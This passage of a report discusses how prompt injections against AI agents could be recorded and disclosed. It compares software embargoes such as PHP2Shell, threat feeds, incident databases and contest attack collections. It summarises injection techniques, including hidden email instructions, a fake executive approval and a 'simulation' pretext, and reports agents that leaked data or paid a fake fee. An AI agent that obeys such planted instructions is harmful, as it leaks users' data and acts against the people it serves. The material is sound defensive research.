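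A company can also sell early warnings as part of its service. Searchlight Cyber's customers got protections against the WordPress flaw two days before the fix was available. This is good for the customers, but if the operators of a prompt injection record sold the same advantage, small site owners and student projects would stay exposed for longer than paying customers.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language used by around 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs of one flaw to 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, and every proposed repair had drawbacks. The work repeatedly stalled, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

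On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz did so 13 days later. Since three teams had found the fault within two weeks, attackers might well find it too, and the risk would have grown with a longer embargo. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies wanted secrecy because AI models can now turn a newly discovered flaw into an exploit very quickly.

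The fixes came out 71 days after Calif's report. CERT/CC's usual deadline would have fallen in September and Project Zero's in November.

The embargo failed in its last two days:

- On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' CVE IDs began circulating online.
- Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the PHP Foundation believes they helped people develop exploits.
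- Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard released packages containing the fix, which it had received in confidence. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the maintainers responded by bringing the release forward by one day. They could not release it immediately because they were still packaging it.

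Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified acting early. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports were unreliable. The PHP Foundation had checked several supposed exploits that Tuesday and found none that worked. But Lorenc was right to suspect that attackers had a head start. Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Amazon detected an attempt on 17 October. That was three days before the rumours spread, so the attacker had either obtained the details privately or found the flaws independently.

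OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the company's decoy servers received the first suspicious request on the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix. A record that dated an injection by its first sighting could also easily be off by a few days, since the date depends on whose sensors were positioned to detect it.

Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that some organisations, including Japan's banks, took their websites offline. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded.

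SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation four days later. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses. Adel Karimi of Perplexity had seen attackers gain control of a decoy server 35 times, but he had set it up to make the attack easy. There were no publicly known victims. Unit 42 had withdrawn a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

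CISA added both flaws to its catalogue that day. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts on the company's decoys by 28 October and two successes, both from one address. These counts don't give a success rate for real websites, because decoys are not a random sample of servers and many attempts may have come from the same few scripts.

But also on 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network linked to the US government. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of them caused by an incomplete earlier fix for PHP2Shell.

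Krazit thinks the process broke down at the decisive moment. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thinks the embargo largely held, because the biggest hosting companies had the fixes before the public did. Both descriptions are reasonable. But Whittaker also says everyone was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit, so the small number of known break-ins is weak evidence that the embargo worked.

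In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) looks back in December at what some called "Black October" and asks whether the industry overreacted. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that had temporarily limited access to their sites. A low victim count can't settle this, because the shutdowns and hurried updates may have kept it low.

Prompt injections lack the technical difficulty that may have limited PHP2Shell, where attackers needed days to get an exploit working on a favourable server. Anyone can attempt an injection with almost no effort by pasting a sentence into a web page, although it may not work.

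### Is there a fix to wait for?

An embargo makes sense if a fix is coming. As David C argued, there may never be a fix for prompt injection in general, so an embargo that lasted until there was one could be permanent.

Vendors can fix some faults in individual products, though. In 2025 Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak private data through the address of an image. Microsoft closed that route on its own servers before Aim published. The fix stopped this particular attack but did not make the underlying model immune to instructions in emails.

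*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an even clearer case. The company Manifold Security found that any browser extension could fake a user's click to make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email and documents, because Claude's extension did not check whether the click was real. Adding that check is an ordinary software repair, and Manifold could sensibly wait for it before publishing.

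Most injections that the web scans found are just instructions to the model and don't depend on a fault like this. Defenders can prepare at most a blocking rule or a retrained detector for them, so a short delay could be useful even without a real fix. A 90-day delay would mostly protect people who weren't going to act anyway.

### Is there an owner to notify?

PHP has one group of maintainers, whereas a prompt injection could concern the site's owner, the company that hosts it, and the maker of every agent that might read the page.

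A site's owner is often the wrong person to notify, because site operators wrote most of the injections found in Common Crawl. A publisher might explain what the text was for, but a scammer would learn which page had been found and move to another. When a stranger has planted the text in a comment or job advert, the owner can remove it from that page, but not from other sites.

Notifying an agent's maker is most useful when the injected text shows which agent it targets. Some of the GitHub attacks did this by naming the agent's real tools, but a request for random numbers could be meant for any model.

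Notices also take time to review. Between 1 July and late October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. If a record sent every agent maker a notice for each of the thousands of injections that the web scans found, most makers would probably stop reading the notices. Sending one notice per template would be more manageable.

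### Is there still a secret?

Before disclosure, usually only a few people know about a software flaw. A prompt injection on a public page is already visible to anyone who looks at the code, and many stay online for months. Leaving it out of the record can't hide it from the attacker who wrote it. By VulnCheck's reasoning, defenders should hear about it within days.

A public record would help attackers by putting injections in one place, even if every entry came from the open web. Infected pages are so rare that someone looking for injections to copy would otherwise have to search a great many pages or already know the right phrases. A competent attacker, however, could repeat the scans that found them.

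Some information would be secret until the record published it. A test result showing that a certain text hijacks a certain company's agent is as sensitive as an unpatched flaw, and it may not be obvious from the page. Text from private emails would also be secret, as would injections that a page shows only to visitors it identifies as agents. An embargo is therefore easier to justify for test results and private material than for the fact that a public page contains an injection.

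Early notices like Project Zero's may be a useful compromise. The record could announce, for example, that a new technique targets browser agents and say when more details should follow, without printing the attack text. The notice would have to be quite vague, because a plain-language description of an attack can be enough to reproduce it.

### Flaws that many vendors share

Disclosing a software vulnerability is already difficult when many products contain the same code. AI models can have the same flaw without sharing code, since the same attack often works on models trained by different companies.

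Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI companies need better ways to receive flaw reports from outsiders. They propose standard reports with rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes that legally protect people who test in good faith, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it concerns. They consider this urgent partly because flaws such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) can transfer between companies' systems.

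A standard report format would suit a record of injections. Each report could state which models someone tested, in what set-up, and how often the injected text worked, so that the next company could repeat the test instead of starting again. Legal protection matters more for people who attack live agents than for those who copy text from public pages.

Sending reports to everyone makes an embargo harder to keep, as PHP2Shell illustrates. Suppose each recipient has a 99% chance of keeping a secret and their leaks are unrelated. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, with 10 recipients, and 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, with 50. Real recipients are not equally careful, and one company may publish because another has, but the risk of a leak still rises as recipients are added.

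Excluding companies from an embargo also leaves their users exposed and without warning. This is a good argument for a short embargo with many recipients. If 50 companies have to know, they are more likely to keep the secret for a week than for three months.

### The EU's new reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents affecting a product, with similar deadlines.

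The act does not mention prompt injection, but it probably covers some attacks. It applies to software and hardware sold in the EU, along with remote processing that the product needs to work. A browser with a built-in agent would normally count, but a chatbot that people only visit as a website probably would not, because most pure online services are outside the act's scope.

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent that sends a user's files to a stranger after following instructions on a web page seems to fit this definition. The duty to report also has a condition that is harder to meet: reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the weakness in somebody's system without permission. A page that only contains an injection does not meet this condition, and neither does a laboratory test like the one in which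 four models paid a fake licence fee. Nearly everything the web scans found would therefore fall outside the duty to report.

It is also unclear when a manufacturer would have to report again. If an agent's general tendency to obey planted text is a single vulnerability, a company might report it once and treat later attacks as instances of it. If every new technique counts separately, the authorities could keep receiving reports about a weakness that nobody knows how to remove.

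Manufacturers have the duty to report, so a researcher who finds a malicious page does not have to tell anyone. The reports are confidential when they arrive, so the people running a public record could not count on seeing them.

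## What threat feeds and AI incident databases miss

Manufacturers' reports under the EU act are confidential, so a public record would have to rely on its own sensors (the crawlers, decoys and agents' logs used to detect attacks) and on whatever other people choose to send. Computer security already has lists built this way, called threat feeds. They are regularly updated and contain indicators, which are things seen in attacks, such as the internet addresses of hostile computers or the fingerprints of malicious files. A company can load a feed into its firewall and block every address on it.

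### How much feeds have in common

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file fingerprints, which they collected hourly from December 2017 to July 2018. They used six measures:

- Volume is the number of indicators in a feed.
- Differential contribution is the share of feed A's indicators that feed B lacks, or |A \ B| / |A|.
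- Exclusive contribution is the share of a feed's indicators that no other feed has.
- Latency is the delay between an indicator's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in this one.
- Accuracy is the share of a feed's indicators that belong there.
- Coverage is the share of everything that belongs in the feed that the feed actually contains.

Differential contribution, the share of one feed's entries that another feed lacks, depends on which of the two feeds is being measured. A small list of password-guessing computers shared 93% of its addresses with a much larger list, but those addresses made up only about 2% of the larger one.

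Most indicators appeared in only one feed. These included 73% of the addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses, 88% of those that guess passwords, and more than 97% of indicators in the other four categories, which include spam and malware. Data from the same feeds in 2016 showed a similar pattern.

Measuring coverage requires an estimate of what the feeds should have contained. For scanning, the researchers got this estimate from a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. There is little legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so traffic to them reveals who is scanning the internet at random. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together contained less than 2% of them. Most feeds listed a typical scanner one to three days after the telescope recorded it.

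The telescope also missed about 15% of the addresses in the feeds, including 92% of those in one feed. Some of these may be errors in the feeds, but an attacker who probes one company's network has no reason to touch the unused addresses that a telescope monitors. Web crawls have a similar weakness, because even a bigger crawl won't find an injection that a page shows only to one company's agent.

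Accuracy was harder to measure, so the researchers looked for obvious mistakes. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 included addresses used by very popular websites, such as GitHub. A company that blocked every address on a feed that listed GitHub's would have kept its programmers from reaching the code they stored there.

### Paid feeds and newer comparisons

Even expensive feeds can overlap very little. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) examined two leading vendors in a market where top feeds cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average they shared only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for those groups, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed the same indicator, the second vendor to do so was on average more than a month behind the first, although that average is based on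 only 44 shared indicators.

The overlap with four free feeds was below 1%. The researchers chose free feeds that others often reuse and counted indicators as valid for 360 days, and both choices should have made overlap more likely.

In 14 interviews, security staff who used threat feeds cared more about saving their analysts' time than about catching every attack, and they liked small feeds with few false alarms. Some users of a prompt injection record would have the same priorities, but an evaluator could not use a small, carefully chosen list to estimate how common attacks are.

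*TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects threat indicators from social media in several languages. Each of six public feeds, including PhishTank, lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of those indicators. Some of the missing indicators may be false alarms, so these percentages may overstate the share of real threats that the feeds miss.

Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) report much better coverage in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*. They found that just two types of public source covered 92.6% of 54 attacks on services such as power and healthcare. But the study included an attack only if some public source had published a sign of it by the day it happened, so the 92.6% figure excludes attacks without one. The study also counted signs published after the attack as coverage.

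Measured delays depend just as much on how researchers count them. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that PhishTank listed phishing domains a median of 4.4 days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, but a mean of 168 days after. A few very late listings can raise the mean that much, and some of those listings may be new attacks on old domains. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by treating an address that reappeared after more than 30 days as a new event. A record of injections would need a similar rule for a sentence that disappears from a page and returns a year later.

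### Estimating what both lists missed

The overlap between two lists can help estimate how much both of them missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the pond. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) examines the use of the same idea to count victims of modern slavery, with lists from organisations such as the police and charities.

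Moore and Clayton compared the phishing sites listed by PhishTank and by a security company over four weeks in 2007. After removing duplicates and setting aside the rock-phish gang's sites, they counted 8,296 sites on PhishTank's list and 8,730 on the company's, with 5,711 on both.

1. Together, the lists contained 8,296 + 8,730 − 5,711 = 11,315 different sites.
2. PhishTank had 5,711 of the company's 8,730 sites, or 65.4%.
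3. If the company's list was a fair sample, PhishTank had 65.4% of all phishing sites.
4. The total was therefore 8,296 / 0.654, or about 12,700.

The general formula for the estimated total is *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the lists and *m* is the number of shared items. By this estimate, about 1,400 sites are on neither list.

The estimate is almost certainly too low, because the formula assumes that being on one list makes a site no more likely to be on the other. Moore and Clayton found that one PhishTank account, PhishReporter, had sent in 63% of the submissions that overlapped with the company's list. The account belonged to an organisation that collects phishing reports, and the company apparently received its reports too. When one organisation sends the same site to both lists, the match isn't evidence of how well either list finds sites, but it still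 increases *m*, which lowers the estimated total.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose PhishReporter supplied 63% of the 5,711 shared sites, or about 3,580, to both lists. Without them, about 4,715 sites remain on PhishTank's list, 5,150 on the company's and 2,130 on both. The formula then gives about 11,400 sites. Adding back the 3,580 brings the total to 15,000, so both lists would have missed about 3,700 sites instead of 1,400. This is only an illustration, because the 63% counts submissions rather than sites and includes submissions of the rock-phish gang's sites, and the company may have found some of PhishReporter's sites by itself.

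Lists can also overlap because some items are easier to find than others. A phishing site advertised in a million emails will probably appear on both lists, while one sent to six accountants may appear on neither. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how researchers used the overlap between six search engines to estimate the size of the web in 1998. When others reanalysed the data in 2004 and allowed for some pages being easier to find, their estimate was about 2.5 times as high.

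Lists that specialise in different things produce the opposite error. The two paid vendors may share few indicators because each sees mainly its own customers' networks. With such a small overlap, the formula could give an enormous total even if the two vendors together had found most of the indicators that existed.

Existing searches for injections would probably lead us to underestimate how many exist. Two teams that search the web for similar lists of well-known phrases will find many of the same pages and miss the same unusual wordings. The large overlap would make it look as though they had found nearly everything.

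### Attacks that no sensor can see

Capture-recapture also assumes that every attack has some chance of appearing on each list. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) includes this among the method's standard assumptions. The assumption is false for prompt injections, because a list built by a web crawler can't include those sent in private email.

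Suppose there are 1,000 injections on public pages and 1,000 in private emails. If two independent crawlers each find 500 of the public ones, with 250 in common, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 500 × 500 / 250 = 1,000. That is the correct number for public pages but only half of the total. Adding a third and fourth crawler would make the estimate look more certain but bring it no closer to 2,000.

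Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a method for estimating how many actions an AI agent took when its logs are missing some of them, using cases where the true count was known. In one experiment, the agent took 86% of its actions through scripts that could run many operations at once, and the logs recorded only the scripts. The method's 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true count about 95% of the time, but did so only 76% of the time. In another test, records of actions that one of the logs couldn't capture were slightly more likely to be lost. The intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time and were barely wider than before, so nobody could have noticed the problem from the result.

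The method worked much better when the sources failed for different reasons. In the main experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that collected two of the logs. With a third source, which recorded the final state of the system, the interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Without it, the figure was 10. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with the data. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.)

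This was one laboratory system, but it suggests that a second web crawler would improve an estimate less than a different kind of sensor would, such as the log of a working browser agent. Pages that both a crawler and an agent could have read would give a usable overlap. A company that can see private emails would still need to count those separately.

The two sources also have to agree on what counts as the same injection. When Theodoro matched records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier, different actions with the same effect looked like one, and in one of the two test settings the success rate fell from 95% to 40%. Matching injection records can lead to the same mistake. If a crawler and an agent find the same template on different pages, the operators must decide whether they are counting templates or pages.

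### Incidents that reach the press

AI incident databases collect events instead of indicators. The best known, the AI Incident Database, covers cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database, so that an event covered by many articles counts as one incident.

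An injection gets into such a database only if somebody notices that an agent did something strange, traces it to the planted text and tells a journalist, and the journalist thinks it worth publishing. If each step happened a quarter of the time, only about 4 in every 1,000 successful attacks would appear. The flan recipe was easy to notice and fun to report, but an agent that quietly forwards somebody's inbox leaves the victim with much less to show a reporter.

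Failed attacks are even less likely to appear in incident databases, since they harm nobody. Hardly any of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found would qualify for inclusion. The number of prompt injection cases in a database is therefore a poor measure of how common the attacks are, although individual cases can be very useful. Press coverage also adds errors. For example, the OECD's automated monitor recorded Zscaler's laboratory test as a real financial loss.

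MITRE, which runs the ATLAS catalogue, started a separate scheme called AI Incident Sharing in 2024. Organisations can submit incidents, and MITRE shares anonymised information with a group of participants. This could bring in cases that never reach the press. But outsiders can't examine the reports, so they can't tell how many concern prompt injection or how many describe the same attack.

### Sharing centres for AI

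Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which member companies exchange warnings. In July 2025 the White House called for one for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security and two other government bodies. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that the project was still an "ongoing policy dialogue" in February 2026, and that a CISA official did not know when it would be finished.

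IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's threat-sharing centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centres could share information about AI threats. That would save time, and their members already know one another. But a small company that builds agents may not belong to any of them, and the same injection could reach a bank, a hospital and a shop, each of which would report it to a different centre.

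Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a government group, announced in July 2026, that would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about vulnerabilities. Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) reports that an alliance including the chip maker Nvidia announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. A findings exchange might suit injections better than a vulnerability exchange, because most injections don't exploit a fault that anyone can repair.

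### Why organisations keep quiet

A company whose agent has leaked a customer's messages has good reasons not to report it. The report could be used against the company in court and could frighten off other customers. It may also be hard to write without exposing more private information, because a useful report includes the email or document around the injected text. Some companies also make money from knowing about attacks that others don't know about. Bouwman and colleagues note that paid vendors vet their customers, partly so that attackers can't see which of their activities have been detected.

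A 2015 US law lets companies share signs of an attack, and ways to defend against it, with one another and the government, and protects them from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and sharing. The law is due to expire again on 11 December 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protection extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long-term renewal is stuck in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

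The industries' lobbying shows that companies value the protection, but not how much more they share because of it. Comparing the volume of sharing before and during the two lapses would be a better test, though companies that expected Congress to restore the law might have kept sharing as usual.

The US government evidently thinks that legal worries still keep some companies from reporting attacks. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters, a US task force met in November to discuss how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force did not adopt any new protection.

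There is some evidence that trust and anonymity help. The head of a threat intelligence team at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that private networks within the industry often provided information earlier than paid vendors did. Their own study depended on anonymity. The vendors' licences forbid customers to pass on their data, but one customer let a researcher analyse the feeds on its premises on condition that nobody name the customer or the vendors. As a result, the public learned how little the two feeds overlapped but not which feeds they were. Similarly, if a record hid its contributors' names, readers could learn about an attack but couldn't judge who had reported it.

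Openness can also work when people share an urgent purpose. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large volunteer community formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection systems already covered 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The volunteers added most where they focused on a new problem, which is encouraging for a record devoted to injections. However, some of the domains missing from existing systems may have been harmless sites that eager volunteers listed by mistake.

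### More reports without more attacks

As more organisations contribute, the number of reports will rise even if attackers do nothing new. Suppose a record receives reports from browser agents, and several new companies join between January and June:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits that the agents log | 1 million | 3 million |
| Injections per million visits | 100 | 50 |
| Reports | 100 | 150 |

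A headline about a 50% rise in reported injections could be accurate even if an agent's chance of encountering one on any given visit had halved.

Real threat feeds change in this way. Li and colleagues compared the daily number of new addresses in the same feeds in 2016 and 2018. The number rose by 1,347% in one feed of scanning computers and fell by 97% in another. Scanning across the internet can't have both risen and fallen, so at least one feed must have changed what it was watching or how. Another feed reposted all its old data at the end of every month, which would look like a monthly wave of attacks to anyone counting new postings. Bouwman and colleagues traced two jumps in one paid vendor's figures to new types of report that led the vendor to publish many indicators at once.

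Better detection has the same effect. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (Haq, Abhishta and colleagues) tracked VirusTotal's results for a fixed set of 1,500 malicious files over 90 days. On average, about 64% of scanners flagged each file at the start and almost 69% did after a month, so the number of detections rose by about 8% even though no files were added.

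Dividing reports by page visits would correct the invented example, but only if the new companies' users visit pages similar to those the existing contributors' users visit. If the new companies make shopping agents, they may encounter more scams because they visit more shops. The operators should also publish a separate trend for the original contributors. They could run each new detector on pages saved in earlier years to distinguish better detection from more attacks. If it finds twice as many injections in those pages as the old detector did, better detection may account for all of a doubling in this year's reports.

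Changes in the law can also change the number of reports. European authorities may receive more reports of exploited flaws after September 2026 simply because manufacturers must send them from then on, and US companies may send fewer if Congress lets the information-sharing law lapse for a third time.

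## Attack collections from games, competitions and communities

The organisers of a hacking contest see every attempt, whereas companies may keep quiet about attacks on their agents. The organisers also know which attempts worked, because they built the target. Contests have therefore collected far more prompt injections than any web scan, with much better evidence of what each one did.

### Letting a program decide

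Tensor Trust is an online game released in 2023. Each player protected an account with instructions telling a language model to let in only someone who entered a secret code. Other players, who could see neither the instructions nor the code, tried to trick the model into replying "access granted" or revealing the code. In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2024) published more than 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences from the game.

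*Tensor Trust* (2023) explains that the game's designers chose a simple text comparison to avoid complicated rules and subjective judgements. The comparison only checks whether a model has written two particular words, which leaves no room for the disagreements PhishTank's moderators could have about what counts as phishing.

The label records only whether an attack succeeded, though. In Gandalf, a similar game, players try to get a password out of a model. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) labels each attack by whether the password came out, not by what the player intended, so a clever attack that just missed and a player typing "hello" would both count as failures. In web scans, by contrast, the text often shows what its author wanted but not whether any agent obeyed.

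Tensor Trust's total also overstates the number of distinct ideas. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) describes how the game showed players the text and result of every attack on their account. The designers expected players to reuse the ones that worked. The collection is now mainly of historical interest, since 78% of the attacks on other players targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. Players also typed their attacks directly to the model, whereas a public record would mostly cover text that an agent finds while doing something else.

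### Microsoft's email contest

LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft researchers helped run between December 2024 and April 2025, was closer to that situation. In it, 839 people wrote emails to an imaginary office worker whose AI assistant would read them (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Its typical task was to summarise the latest messages. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past any detector and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, that message had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

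The organisers recorded each of these steps separately. In the first phase, about 362,000 of 371,000 submissions reached the model. Detectors missed roughly 180,000 of these, but only 3,000 of the missed attacks (1.7%) produced exactly the right message. Detectors caught the other 183,000, of which 21,400 (11.7%) would have produced that message. The caught attacks were therefore about seven times as likely to work on the model. Disguising an instruction seems to make it less effective, so a collection that relies on existing detectors will contain too many blunt attacks and too few subtle ones.

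The researchers released the contest's code, every submission, and a record of which steps each one completed. They could not release one of Microsoft's commercial detectors, so they published its outputs instead. The 461,640 submissions contained 208,095 different texts, all of them attempted attacks. About 29,000 of these, or one in seven, made the assistant send the message, and about 3,000 also evaded the defences.

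### The agent competitions of 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan AI, a security company, has run several contests with government AI institutes and leading AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the company's Agent Red Teaming Challenge, held in March and April 2025. (Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.) Participants tried to make agents with simulated tools break their rules, for example by leaking medical records. An automated judge gave a quick verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts.

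*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test in the company's later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. An attack usually had to cause a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 based on earlier contests and did not tune it on this one. Scoring the reply takes account of what users see, but it brings back some of the subjective judgement that Tensor Trust avoided.

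*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes a third large collection, from a trial of a game called Gandalf Agent Breaker.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Attacks released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | 839 | 461,640 | about 3,000 different texts | all |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | not the full set |
| Gandalf Agent Breaker | 13,920 player sessions | 194,331 different attacks | 10,935 | a weaker subset |
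| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 | 271,588 after removing duplicates | 8,648 | 95 |

Success rates from different contests are hard to compare because they can be calculated from different totals. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge reports an average of 12.7% per user session, but its 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts give a rate of 3.4%. In the Arena, participants could try an attack privately and request a verdict only if it looked promising. They requested 67,634 verdicts, and the 8,648 successes were 13% of the judged attacks but 3% of all attempts.

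The difficulty organisers choose matters just as much. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, and about 34% solved the last one.

Most organisers withheld their best attacks. Gray Swan chose 4,700 attacks from the 2025 challenge for a private leaderboard. It gave each participating AI company the Arena attacks on that company's own models and on open models, and gave the British and American government institutes all of them. Outsiders can ask for a test on the full set of 2,679 selected attacks.

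The 95 public attacks all beat Qwen, an open model, and failed on every closed model. This makes them fairly safe to publish but a poor test of strong agents. None of the selected attacks that beat Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to hijack in the contest. The 44 selected attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. *Breaking Agent Backbones* likewise calls the difference in strength between its open and withheld attacks "stark". Researchers without special access therefore have to rely mainly on LLMail-Inject for strong attacks, but its participants attacked two models that were already modest in 2025.

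### How contest attacks differ from those on the web

Contestants pursue the aim that organisers reward. In LLMail-Inject, that aim was almost always to send one email. The organisers chose this narrow goal so that each set-up would get enough attacks. People who put injections on web pages mostly want to spoil a scraper's output, promote a business or expose a bot. Contest organisers have no reason to collect a publisher's request for random numbers or a polite note on how to summarise a page, so a detector that did well on contest data might still wrongly block thousands of ordinary sites.

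Contestants also know much more about the target than attackers in the wild usually do. In the Arena, they saw the agent's conversation and the exact action they had to cause. LLMail-Inject's participants learned which steps each email had completed and faced no penalty for failures. Teams that beat a text classifier made 89 submissions on average before succeeding, and those that beat a language model acting as judge made 506. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page usually doesn't know which agents will read it and may never find out what they did.

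It is less clear that contests produce more variety. In the Arena, one person wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks that pretended the agent was in a simulation. Versions of this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. On the web, too, nearly all known injections follow a few dozen templates. LLMail-Inject looks more varied because one clustering method left 92,615 of its texts (45%) ungrouped, but that method compared words, and two texts with no words in common can use the same trick.

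Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a 2026 contest that the company ran with a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Lambda sorted 1,433 winning attacks and found that many were not specific to one kind of agent. For example, an attack that showed an expense agent a fake approval from a vice-president used the same trick as one that made a supply agent reorder fifty times too much. This supports sharing attacks across industries, because a bank's record of a trick may help a warehouse.

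A test built from contest attacks can measure how well an agent resists skilled people who know a lot about it. Dziemian and colleagues say their success rates are an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Calling them an upper bound is a little optimistic for someone targeted by a persistent attacker, because that attacker needs to succeed only once. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios.

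A test built from suspected attacks found on the web can measure how an agent handles what people are publishing now, including harmless text that looks suspicious. Most of the real attacks are crude, so passing is weak evidence that the agent is safe against a determined attacker.

### More attacks or more techniques?

In the *PIPETTE* study of November 2026, He and colleagues trained one model on 7,132 attacks from PISmith and another on 4,282 from RL-Hammer. The model trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. Both published tools wrote injections for 560 practice tasks and were rewarded whenever an agent followed one. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer.

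The researchers used two training methods. One rewards the agent for finishing tasks without obeying the injection, and the other has it imitate correct actions. The researchers repeated the work with a second model, Llama-8B.

The researchers tested the results on 40 tasks from a different environment, with three attack methods not used in the agents' training. One method used fixed texts, and the other two revised each attack up to about 250 times. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked. The last column is for the researchers' own attack tool, part of a system called PIPETTE.

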